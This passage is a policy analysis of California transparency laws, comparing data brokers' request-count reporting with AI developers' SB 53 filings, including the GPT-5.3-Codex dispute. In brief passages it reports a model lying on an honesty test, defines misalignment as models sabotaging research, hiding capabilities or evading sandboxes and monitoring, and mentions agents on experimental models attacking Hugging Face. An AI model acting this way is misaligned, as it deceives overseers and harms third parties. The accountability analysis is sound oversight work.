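Greisz found that registering on time separated brokers that had posted figures from those that hadn't more sharply than anything in the later regression. Of the 409 brokers that had registered by the January deadline, 260 (64%) had posted figures, compared with 33 of the 118 late registrants (28%). A few of the late registrants may have been new brokers that registered before they had to and owed no 2023 figures, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. Companies that miss one deadline apparently tend to miss the next. Brokers that never registered would probably have done even worse.

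The two studies together also help answer the objection that the duty was too new for brokers to have mastered it. Gueorguieva and colleagues acknowledge that some brokers may still have been working out how to report, but reply that brokers had had over three years' notice. Jennifer King, one of the researchers, repeated this in Stanford HAI's article. The dates don't support that claim, at least for the Delete Act, which became law in October 2023, less than two years before the July 2025 deadline.

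A better reply is that July 2025 was not the first deadline. The timeline in CalPrivacy's *From Legislation to Reality* (2025), a slide presentation about the Act, gives 1 July 2024 as the deadline for brokers to post their first figures. The state's 2025 registration form gave brokers the same deadline, according to Kelley Drye's *Data Brokers Must Provide Full 2023 Metrics in CPPA Registrations*, a law firm's note to clients. Some brokers may still have been confused, since another law firm, Perkins Coie, listed the July 2025 posting among several "new obligations".

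The share of brokers that had posted anything went from 56% in November 2024 to 54% in August 2025. It should have risen if unfamiliarity had been the main problem. Greisz's 2024 count used looser rules and came four and a half months after the deadline, while the 2025 count came six weeks after. These differences could hide a small improvement, but hardly a large one.

### Why the counts were missing

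Gueorguieva and colleagues put much of the blame on the law's method of collecting the figures, because anyone who wants to monitor brokers has to gather the evidence from more than 500 websites. The researchers see some irony in the fact that an industry that sells centralised records escapes scrutiny because its own records are scattered.

There is also no standard form, and Greisz points out that the statute, read alone, doesn't make clear whether a broker must report one total or a separate number for each type of request. The older CCPA regulations do require separate numbers, but brokers have done both. A company called Salutary Data posted one total, while Acxiom, one of the largest brokers, broke its figures down by type. Even the CPPA has sometimes combined the two kinds of request to know in its presentations.

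This confusion could explain why brokers so often left out the same two counts. Perkins Coie's summary of the duty mentions requests to delete, access and opt out, so a broker that relied on it would have posted those three counts and missed the other two. Brokers may also have left out the count of requests to limit because a business has to offer that right only if it uses or discloses sensitive information. A broker that holds none might reasonably think it has nothing to report for that count, but it would fail the study's test unless its policy mentioned that it holds none.

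In Greisz's data, the published figures matched the legal list poorly. Among brokers that reported at least 100 requests from Californians, 115 gave a count of deletion requests, but only 29 gave a count of requests to limit. Thirty-one gave a count of requests to correct information, which isn't on the list.

The lag between website and registry figures is also confusing. The researchers think it needs a clearer explanation, and it may be one reason so many websites showed figures for the wrong year.

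These explanations don't cover the brokers that posted nothing, since a broker that misread the list or mixed up the years would still have put some numbers on its website. Many of them may have had the figures ready. 199 brokers with no counts on their websites had at least one in the registry for the same year, although some of those could be blanks recorded as zeros. Lack of attention or motive is a more likely explanation for these brokers than unclear requirements. Greisz suggests that brokers may forget in the months between registering and posting, or may decide that a minor part of the law isn't worth the trouble. The Delete Act also sets no fine for failing to post.

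The researchers' main remedy is a single public repository where every broker enters its figures in a standard, machine-readable format. That would probably fix most of the omissions by brokers that already post something, because a form with five labelled boxes makes it fairly clear what to enter. But the form would have to reject empty boxes, or at least record them as empty. Otherwise missing counts would be recorded as zeros, as they were in the 2025 registry.

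## Checking AI developers' filings for missing items

SB 53 has no standard form, so anyone who wants to repeat the broker check on AI developers must first write a checklist. The copy of the statute hosted by ETO AGORA lists ten topics for the frontier AI framework, eleven items for a large developer's transparency report, and a few rules on timing and upkeep. A reader can mark some of these present or absent, but others will often be too vague to mark, and the yearly review may leave no public record.

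### A checklist for SB 53

| Duty | What an outsider can mark | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework** | | |
| 1. Use of national, international and industry standards | Present or absent | "Informed by best practice" names no standard |
| 2. Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Often too vague | A threshold needs no number |
| 3. Safeguards that follow from the assessments | Often too vague | A list of safeguards may not show what triggers each one |
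| 4. Review before release or extensive internal use | Present or absent | The law doesn't define "extensively" |
| 5. Use of third-party assessors | Present or absent | "Where appropriate" may be the whole answer |
| 6. Updates, and what counts as a substantial modification | Present or absent | The developer sets the test |
| 7. Security of unreleased model weights | Often too vague | Developers have good reason to withhold details |
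| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | Often too vague | The description need not include a procedure |
| 9. Internal governance | Present or absent | A named committee may have no power to stop a release |
| 10. Risk from internal use | Often too vague | Outsiders can't see how the company uses its models |
| **Transparency report** | | |
| Seven basic facts | Present or absent | Very little |
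| Summaries of risk assessments and their results (two items) | Present or absent | The developer decides how much to summarise |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Present or absent | "Extent" has no unit |
| Other steps taken under the framework | Often too vague | Only the developer knows every step it took |
| Publication by the release date | Present or absent | The model may not count as new or substantially modified |
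| **Upkeep** | | |
| Yearly review of the framework | Usually impossible to tell | A review that changes nothing may leave no trace |
| New version and justification within 30 days of a material change | Partly | The law doesn't define "material" |
| Explanation of redactions | Present or absent | Only visible redactions prompt the question |

The verdicts are judgments based on the statute's wording, and actual documents could turn out better or worse.

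A large developer must review its framework every year but only has to update it "as appropriate", which is a looser duty than ZwillGen's summary suggests. An unchanged framework could therefore mean that the developer reviewed it and was satisfied, or that nobody reviewed it. A "last reviewed" date on the cover would help readers tell which, but the law doesn't require one.

Changes are easier to catch because anyone can save dated copies and compare them, as Gueorguieva and colleagues did with privacy policies. It is harder to decide whether a change needed a published justification, because the law does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025).

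A developer that redacts part of a document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and must keep the unredacted text for five years. It doesn't have to explain details it never wrote down. A cautious company may therefore prefer a short, general paragraph to a detailed one with redactions, even though the redacted version would tell readers more.

### Why an approach is easier to supply than a number

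A reader can easily tell whether a broker has reported 412 deletion requests, reported zero or left the number out. But a developer that has to describe how it "approaches" capability thresholds could write only that it sets them with expert advice and revisits them regularly. That answer states no threshold, but a reader can't mark the item absent because the answer is on topic and may well be true.

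A developer can also answer a required item by saying that it doesn't do what the item covers. For example, one that never uses outside evaluators can describe its approach to third-party assessment by writing that it relies on its own staff.

The legislature knew it was asking for little. In its analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach". Yet the findings at the start of the act call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". SB 53 made the reporting mandatory but does not clearly standardize it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, November 2026) still lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California has to make.

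Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports an argument for keeping the reporting requirements loose: the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. This is a reasonable argument against having the state choose the thresholds, but a weaker one against requiring each developer to state testable thresholds of its own.

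One of Gallagher's examples shows the difference a number makes. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Whatever one thinks of that reply, outsiders could see the conflict because xAI had written down a figure. If it had promised only to "prioritise honesty", there would have been nothing to compare the score with. (Numbers have their own problems. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just under the line.)

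This suggests testing the items that are "often too vague" by trying to describe something the developer could do that would plainly break the commitment. If nobody can, the filing covers the topic without committing the developer to anything. Two people should apply the test separately and publish their disagreements, because it requires much more judgment than reading a number off a privacy policy.

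### How small omissions add up

Suppose a transparency report has 12 items, the 11 in the statute plus publication on time, and each is present 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that a report is complete is then 0.95^12, or 54%. Reports would lack an average of 0.6 items, but almost half would fail a test that requires all 12. For 95% of reports to pass, each item would have to be present 99.6% of the time.

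Real omissions probably cluster in the same reports, as they did among brokers, because the same staff are likely to write the whole report. If every omission fell in the same 5% of reports, 95% of reports would pass, not 54%.

The small number of developers makes the pass rate even less informative. If eight developers each filed one report with a 54% chance of being complete, between two and seven reports would be complete about 97% of the time. The pass rate could therefore be 25% or 88% without any difference in how carefully the companies worked. With so few companies, it makes more sense to publish the whole grid, showing every item for each company, than a single percentage.

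### Which developers have published frameworks

Nobody appears to have published that grid for SB 53 or a systematic review of compliance with the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice. The evidence comes from indexes with broader aims and from critics of particular companies.

The most useful snapshot is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer edition covers nine companies and uses evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect. The institute collected public documents and survey answers on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded each company in each area, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

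| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Grade for safety frameworks | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | Not a full one |

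All five American companies had published a framework. If SB 53 covers only those five, the publication rate is 100%. If it covers all nine companies in the sample, the rate is 56%, close to the share of brokers that had posted any counts. The true rate depends on which of the other four the law covers, and on companies outside the sample, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

Even the 100% figure is weak evidence of the law's effect. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. Gallagher cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s count of 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025, before the law took effect. For most of these companies, the law made an existing practice compulsory, whereas few data brokers would probably have published request counts voluntarily.

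Publishing a framework also satisfies only the first item on the checklist. The Future of Life Institute found that the American companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision-making authority. SB 53 doesn't require quantitative thresholds or independent audits, but it does require a framework to cover governance and pre-release review, so a framework without clear decision-making authority comes closer to missing a required item. For example, the institute couldn't tell which body inside Google DeepMind can stop a release independently of the company's executives. It also found that xAI had no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a deployment decision. If that is right, xAI's framework may fall short on safeguards, though xAI could presumably point to some sentence about them.

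### Late documents

Lateness should be the easiest failure to prove, since documents and models both have release dates. Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, cites xAI as an example. In February 2025, xAI published a draft framework that was mostly placeholders. The fuller version came in August, six months after the voluntary deadline xAI had accepted at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. SB 53 was not yet law.

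The other example comes from SB 53's first year. On 12 February 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that spends longer on hard problems. The updated Deep Think scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had done additional safety evaluations. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on that model.

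If Gallagher is right, people used a new frontier model for seven days before its report appeared, although SB 53 requires the report by the day of release. If Google's first answer was right, the report was late only if the update was a "substantial" modification, and Google's own framework sets the test for that. The jump in the score doesn't settle the matter, because the same model can do much better on a reasoning test when given more computing time. An outsider can therefore measure the delay but can't tell whether the report was late.

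Outsiders would find it harder to check filings in Europe than in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU code, according to METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models. But the EU AI Act requires developers to send disclosures about their models directly to regulators, while California requires developers to publish theirs, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). A journalist counting missing items in Europe would have to rely mostly on what the companies had published for other reasons.

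### What the transparency indexes measure

The other large index predates SB 53's duties. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies in December 2025 on how much they disclose about their main models. The average was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each.

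These scores partly depend on what the companies themselves reported. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies submitted a report on their model, and the research team prepared reports for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. The assessed models, such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3, were several months old by then. The index is therefore a baseline from just before SB 53 took effect, and a later edition could show whether disclosure improved.

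Companies that sell only to other businesses scored considerably higher for transparency than those that also or only serve consumers. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that on the resources used to build a model, the four business-focused companies earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine. Business customers may be better at demanding documentation. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that disclosure mainly reflects how much each company chooses to prioritise it rather than industry-wide incentives, which SB 53 was supposed to change for catastrophic risk.

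A low score on either index isn't evidence of a violation, because much of what the indexes reward goes beyond the law:

- The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers training data and environmental impact. SB 53 requires neither.
- The AI Safety Index covers watermarks, user privacy and military use. One indicator concerns whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another whether it endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence.
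- A third project, by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, examined how 13 model providers share information about usage and support research on social impact, according to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026). SB 53's transparency report has to cover a model's intended uses, not its actual ones.

Perhaps companies should disclose everything the indexes cover. But to check whether a developer obeyed the law, a reader has to pick out the few indicators that overlap with it, mainly those on risk assessment, outside testing and safety frameworks. Even on these topics, the institute's grades measure quality rather than completeness. A C- for Meta's framework could describe a document that covers all ten topics poorly or one that covers seven of them well. The experts also chose their own weights, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't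 see how far they disagreed.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the group argued that OpenAI had skipped a safeguard its framework required. OpenAI had published both the framework and a system card for the model, so checking for missing documents would not have revealed the alleged violation, which people found by comparing the two documents.

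A table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists a threshold, the associated risk and the required safeguards for each dangerous capability. For a model with "High" cybersecurity capability, these include safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". Misalignment here means that the model works against its developer, for example by sabotaging research or hiding what it can do. The entry contains no further condition.

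The next column, on risks, does contain one. OpenAI warned there that a model able to get around its sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had "recently realized" that its framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both the cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence that this model had the autonomy. OpenAI also conceded that its monitoring of internal use, which doesn't work in real time, would not be adequate for the kind of safeguards report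 that internal deployment risks call for. It could therefore hardly argue that it had met the requirement, so its defence was that the requirement didn't apply.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who was "confident in our compliance" with SB 53 and similar laws. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, answered that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher adds that two other critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, reached the same conclusion.

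The critics' reading fits the text better. In another table in the framework, OpenAI listed a misalignment safeguards report as the response to long-range autonomy in a model that also has a High capability in any tracked category. If the cybersecurity entry applied only to models with long-range autonomy, it would largely repeat that entry. But OpenAI's reading has some support. The risk column presumably explains what the safeguard is for, and OpenAI labelled the responses in the other table only "potential", so the cybersecurity entry could have been meant to make one of them a commitment.

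OpenAI's defence also depends on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which nobody could check well. The company acknowledged that it had no robust test for this and relied on substitutes and its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped rankings for completing tasks autonomously. According to the system card, US government testers saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. This does not show that it could run an attack with nobody directing it. But OpenAI had treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability, and it was noticeably less cautious about autonomy.

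No official finding on the dispute is public. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. California has since acted against OpenAI over a different event, a July 2026 cyberattack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face by agents running on experimental OpenAI models. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces a subpoena in that investigation and says the office is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly. The state sued in November. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53.

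OpenAI promised in the system card to make its meaning explicit in future versions of the framework. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change, but new wording wouldn't settle whether OpenAI violated the old version.

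### The advantage of writing less

Critics could make their case against OpenAI because its framework tied a specific safeguard to a specific capability level. A developer that wants to avoid such disputes can write a vaguer framework, and Gallagher accuses Anthropic of doing this. Anthropic already had a detailed voluntary policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and shortly before SB 53 took effect it published a separate document for the new law, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Gallagher describes the new document as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

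Gallagher advocates stricter rules, and there is a more sympathetic explanation. A company that can be fined for breaking its framework has reason to keep experimental commitments in a separate document, where it can revise them as it learns. Anthropic had also endorsed SB 53. But it soon weakened the voluntary policy too. In February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

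Only the framework Anthropic published for SB 53 should count towards the checklist's ten topics. A reader who takes the thresholds from the voluntary policy and the governance rules from the framework could credit Anthropic with covering all ten, even if neither document does so alone. The voluntary policy still matters legally in one respect, because the law bans materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk wherever the developer makes them.

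## Testing whether reported statements are true

A company can file every required item and still get the facts wrong. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* reports that CalPrivacy has fined brokers for inaccurate registration entries. But enforcing such rules first requires someone to notice that a statement is false. An outsider who doubts a data broker's figures can check whether they agree with one another, compare them with a second copy, or send the broker a request and observe the result.

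### Whether the figures add up

For each type of request, the number a broker received should equal the number it complied with plus the number it denied. If a broker reports that it received 400 deletion requests, complied with 350 and denied 20, then 30 are unaccounted for. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that 7% of brokers had posted totals that didn't add up.

The failure rate is higher among brokers whose sums could be checked, which excludes those that posted nothing and the 15% that gave totals but left out how many requests they complied with. If the failure rate and the 15% are both shares of all 522 brokers, about 37 of 206 testable brokers failed, or 18%. If they are shares of only the 284 that posted something, about 20 of 241 failed, or 8%.

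A report's figures can be accurate even if they don't add up. Brokers have 45 days to answer a deletion request, so a request that arrived in late December 2024 might count as received in 2024 but not as complied with or denied until 2025. The check is also better at catching carelessness than dishonesty, because a broker that invents its figures can easily make them add up.

Missing labels make reported figures harder to check than arithmetic errors do. A reader who doesn't know the year of a figure can't choose the right copy to compare it with, and the year was wrong or unverifiable for 44% of brokers. Readers also need to know where the requests came from for the same comparison, but 69% of the policies didn't say. Another 22% stated that the figures covered Californians, and 9% that they covered the whole country or the world.

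### Two copies of the same figures

The 2024 counts on brokers' websites should be identical to those in the 2026 registry, which CalPrivacy posted in April 2026. Gueorguieva and colleagues matched 457 brokers across the two sources by name, trade name and known aliases.

| Result of the comparison | Brokers | Share of the 457 |
|---|---|---|
| Same counts in both places, all identical | 27 | 5.9% |
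| No conflicting counts, but some in the registry were missing from the website | 315 | 68.9% |
| At least one count differed | 115 | 25.2% |

The 5.9% understates the brokers' accuracy, because most of the others failed by leaving counts off their websites. For 199 of the 315 brokers in the middle row, the website had no counts to compare. That leaves 258 brokers with figures in both places. Of these, 143 had figures that matched wherever a comparison was possible and 115, or 45%, did not, which is still a poor result because both places are supposed to report the same numbers.

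The researchers found 494 conflicting figures, and most of the differences were small. The registry figure was higher in 271 cases, by a median of 62 requests, and lower in 223, by a median of 37. That split looks more like sloppy record-keeping than a common effort to mislead the state.

A few differences were very large, and the researchers have no explanation for them. The advertising data company Tapad posted more than 29 million requests on its website but registered 2,537. T-Mobile USA posted more than 16 million and registered 1.6 million, and AtData posted 1.4 million and registered about 136,000.

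The totals that T-Mobile and AtData posted on their websites may cover requests from the whole country, while their registry entries cover only Californians. Both companies registered about a tenth of what they had posted, and California has about 12% of the US population. A dropped digit would produce much the same ratio. Neither explanation works for Tapad, which registered less than one request for every 10,000 it had posted.

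Errors of this size can distort industry-wide totals. Gueorguieva and colleagues' averages imply that brokers' websites showed about 11 million deletion requests and 120 million opt-outs for 2024. *Let My Data Go* (van Kempen, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2026) uses the registry instead and reports 58 million deletion requests and 99 million opt-outs. The registry includes brokers that posted nothing online, so its totals should be higher. But its opt-out total is about 21 million lower, a gap that Tapad's entry alone could explain.

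Two copies of a figure can match and still be wrong, since one employee may have entered the same wrong number in both. If the copies differ, the mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong. Gueorguieva and colleagues treat the differences as evidence of inconsistent reporting and don't claim that either figure is false.

### Zeros that nobody reported

The comparison would have been more informative if the registry had left unanswered questions blank. Suppose one broker received no deletion requests in 2024 and enters 0, while another received 5,000 and skips the question. The registry shows 0 for both. The first broker certified its zero under penalty of perjury, and an outsider could try to disprove it. The agency filled in the second zero, so that broker never claimed to have received no requests. From the published registry, nobody can tell which brokers skipped the question, count how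 many did, or accuse the second broker of a false statement.

Gueorguieva and colleagues found that the registry had more filled-in counts than the website did for 412 of the 457 brokers. When they ignored zeros, this was true of only 320. For roughly 92 brokers, then, the extra entries may all be blanks recorded as zeros.

They also repeated the comparison treating every gap on a website as a zero, the way the registry treats gaps. The number of brokers with conflicting figures rose from 115 to 365. The number of figures that were higher in the registry rose from 271 to 1,939, so brokers had given the state about 1,668 non-zero counts that they hadn't put on their websites. Recording those gaps as zeros would have made omissions look like contradictions.

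Journalists and officials who use the registry run into the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* reports that close to 150 of about 570 registered brokers said they had received no deletion requests from Californians. If that number comes from the registry's entries, some of the 150 may not have said this.

### Sending brokers a request

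Neither of the tests described so far requires evidence from outside the company. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, gathered such evidence in two studies by sending real requests to data brokers.

In the earlier study, *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance* (van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues, 2025), one of the researchers used their own identity to ask 454 brokers what data they held, in late 2024 and early 2025. The study excluded another 89 registered brokers, mostly because they were duplicates or the researcher couldn't reach them. Of the 454, 195 (43%) never answered, including 69 that had acknowledged the request. The response rate was 71.5% for brokers with a web form and 42.4% for brokers that took requests by email. One broker refused, wrongly claiming that the researcher didn't live in California.

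The team sent access requests rather than deletion requests because a broker can claim to have deleted data without proving it. An access request at least requires the broker to search its records.

In the later study, van Kempen and colleagues did send deletion requests, but in the name of an invented person. Between October and December 2025, they sent 322 brokers a deletion request from this person and 358 brokers an opt-out request from a second invented person. Only 97 of the 322 brokers (30%) reported the result of the deletion request. Some of the others may have thought that the confirmation page after the web form was answer enough.

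In the study, 2.5% of brokers claimed to have deleted the invented person's data, or about eight brokers if the rate refers to all 322. They may have meant that they had deleted the request, which contained a name and an email address. Otherwise the claim was false, and the researchers could tell because they knew there was nothing to delete. Three brokers also began sending marketing emails to the invented people, although the law allows brokers to use the details in a request only to handle it.

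A deletion request in an invented person's name can expose a false claim of deletion, but it can't show whether brokers delete real data. Some brokers may also have ignored the requests because they suspected fraud. Van Kempen and colleagues suggest a better test, in which volunteers ask brokers to delete their data and later ask the same brokers for access to any data they still hold.

Some requests never reach the broker. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined the request processes of 250 brokers, without submitting requests on the scale that the Irvine teams did. They sampled 50 brokers that had posted no request counts, ranked the rest by number of requests and sampled 50 from each quarter, then weighted the results to represent the whole registry. 43% of brokers did not offer a way to exercise all six privacy rights, and 10% had a broken link, email address or phone number. 37% demanded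 proof of identity for requests where the law forbids it. One opt-out required solving eight CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep out bots) in a row.

In the half of the sample with fewer requests, 55% of brokers lacked a process for at least one right, compared with 18% in the other half. (The lower half presumably includes the 50 brokers that had posted no counts.) Perhaps brokers that hear from few people don't bother to build a proper process. But a poor process may also keep the count low, in which case a broker can truthfully report zero requests because people had no working way to send one.

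### Why most requests can succeed while many brokers don't answer

Brokers that published outcomes reported complying with more than 80% of most types of request, and with 73% of requests to know. These rates and the Irvine studies' findings could both be right, so the studies don't show that the rates are false.

Suppose one large broker receives 1,000 requests and complies with 950, while nine small ones receive ten each and ignore them all. Together they comply with 950 of 1,090 requests, or 87%, but a customer who writes to all ten will hear from only one. The published rates may also leave out the worst brokers, since almost half posted nothing, and a broker that never opens its privacy inbox may not count the requests in it. A Californian therefore can't use the reported rates to judge how likely a given broker is to respond, even if every number behind them is accurate.

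The later Irvine study allows a more direct test. Its 322 deletion requests all went out in 2025, and brokers' counts for that year are due in the registry in January 2027. If the registry shows zero deletion requests for any of the 322 brokers, that broker will have left out at least one. The broker might say that it doesn't count requests from people it can't verify, but the law requires brokers to report requests received. If the registry still turns blanks into zeros, the broker could also say that it left the field blank.

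### What "reported deleted" establishes

Since August 2026 the state has had a much larger set of claims about deletion, from the DROP platform. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), published on 6 October, gives the number of users as more than 550,000. It puts the share whose information at least one broker had deleted at 99%, and the share with deletions by 100 or more brokers at 70%. (The page describes the period since 1 August as three months, but it was about two.)

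Six days later, the agency announced that the number of profiles "reported deleted" was approaching 100 million (Tobin, 2026, in *The Fine Print*, a column on the blog of the privacy company Sirveil). By 24 November, more than 600,000 users had averaged over 200 deletions each, according to the agency's departing director (Smalley, 2026, *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure*). That implies more than 120 million deletions.

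CalPrivacy receives the results that brokers report but never sees the records behind them, because the matching happens on the brokers' own computers. CalPrivacy's *Processing DROP requests* explains that a broker downloads lists of identifiers that DROP has hashed, or turned into scrambled codes, then hashes its own records the same way and looks for matches. For each row in a list, the broker sends back one of four results, which Kelley Drye's *Getting Ready to Use the DROP* gives as deleted, opted out of sale, exempted or not found.

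A broker can accurately report "deleted" and still hold some of a person's data. Tobin points out that the rules let a broker keep exempt information and anything it collected directly from the person, and delay deleting backup copies until it restores or uses them.

The totals are also hard to reconcile with the earlier Irvine study. The average DROP user got more than 200 deletions from about 660 brokers. But when the Irvine researcher asked 454 brokers for access, only 22 of the 259 that answered supplied any personal data.

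Part of the gap may come from how deletions are counted. DROP has six lists, including one for email addresses and one that combines name, birth date and ZIP code. A broker that finds the same person on both lists might report two deletions, and it is unclear whether CalPrivacy counts that as one or two. Brokers also have to match several details before they release data, while a single email address can be enough for a deletion. One researcher also isn't representative of Californians. But some brokers may have told the researcher that they held nothing when they did, and the DROP totals can't rule that out.

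So the totals show that many brokers are using the platform and claiming deletions on a large scale, which nobody could have said a year earlier, but they don't show how much data is gone. They also leave out the "not found" and "exempted" answers, which a dishonest broker that wants to keep a profile is more likely to give than a false report of deletion. Tobin proposes that the agency publish the count for each of the four results, which would at least reveal brokers with suspiciously few matches.

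Outsiders have started to test the claims. The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asks readers to help find out whether brokers comply. Researchers can't easily repeat the experiment with invented people, because DROP verifies that its users live in California. CalPrivacy could run that test by adding the scrambled details of invented people to the lists. If a broker reported deleting one of them, its report would be suspect, though this wouldn't catch false reports of "not found". Independent audits, which begin in 2028, could compare brokers' reported results with their records.

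### Testing an AI developer's statements

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a "trust but verify" law. Developers design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. In the same guide, they conclude that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, outsiders will have to do much of the checking, and they can adapt all three of the broker tests.

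**Comparing a developer's own documents.** This is like checking a broker's sums, and critics used it to build their case over GPT-5.3-Codex. A test result that doesn't identify the version of the model has the same flaw as a broker's count with no year. A developer may test several versions before release, so a reader can't assume that a result from an early one applies to the model on sale.

**Repeating an evaluation.** Anyone with access to a released model can test it by asking it questions, much as the Irvine researchers tested brokers by sending them requests. Here too, a result that differs from the developer's may not mean that the developer's report was false. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, tried it on the released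 o3 in April 2025, and the model solved about 10%. The released model was not the version OpenAI had tested, OpenAI may have allowed more computing time, and Epoch AI used a different set of problems. The same differences could also produce different results on a test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks.

Tests by outsiders can refute some statements more easily than they can confirm them. If a developer reports that a model can't help a novice attack a power grid, a single outsider who gets that help disproves the statement, but several who fail may only have prompted the model badly. Outsiders also usually have to test the model with its safeguards on, while a developer can remove them to measure its abilities. A low score in an outside test may therefore reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

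Outside testers with special access can do more, but the public may learn their results only through the developer. For example, the public learned from OpenAI's system card that US government testers had found GPT-5.3-Codex could keep working on cyber tasks for tens of hours. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this finding, which counts somewhat against its statement that it had no evidence of long-range autonomy, but it also chose which of the testers' findings to publish.

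**Logs and staff.** An evaluation log records what the testers asked, how the model answered and how many attempts they made. A checker can use it to recount the failures and see whether the developer left any runs out of its summary. The developer made the log, so it isn't fully independent, but thousands of time-stamped answers are harder to fake than one sentence in a report. Employees can add what the log leaves out, such as whether a review took place before the release or whether managers changed a threshold after seeing a result. Their memories and motives vary, so an account is more reliable when two employees agree on it. Outsiders rarely get either kind of evidence unless someone leaks it or a court orders its release.

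From January 2027, large developers will have to give New York much of what they already give California. The data broker comparison suggests that checking duplicate filings against each other can expose a surprising number of errors. But developers may send both states the same text, and then a false sentence would match in both filings. The check is more useful when the documents have different authors, such as a developer's account of an outside evaluation and the evaluator's own report.

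How much of this an outsider can do depends on the statement:

| Statement by the developer | Possible second source | Can the public use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, languages and kinds of output | The product itself | Yes |
| Score on a public test | A repeat of the test on the released model | Yes, if the developer identifies the version and method |
| The released model refuses dangerous requests | Attempts to get round the safeguards | Yes, within the law and the terms of use |
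| Result of a confidential test for dangerous capabilities | Outside evaluators, test logs | Only if the evaluators may publish |
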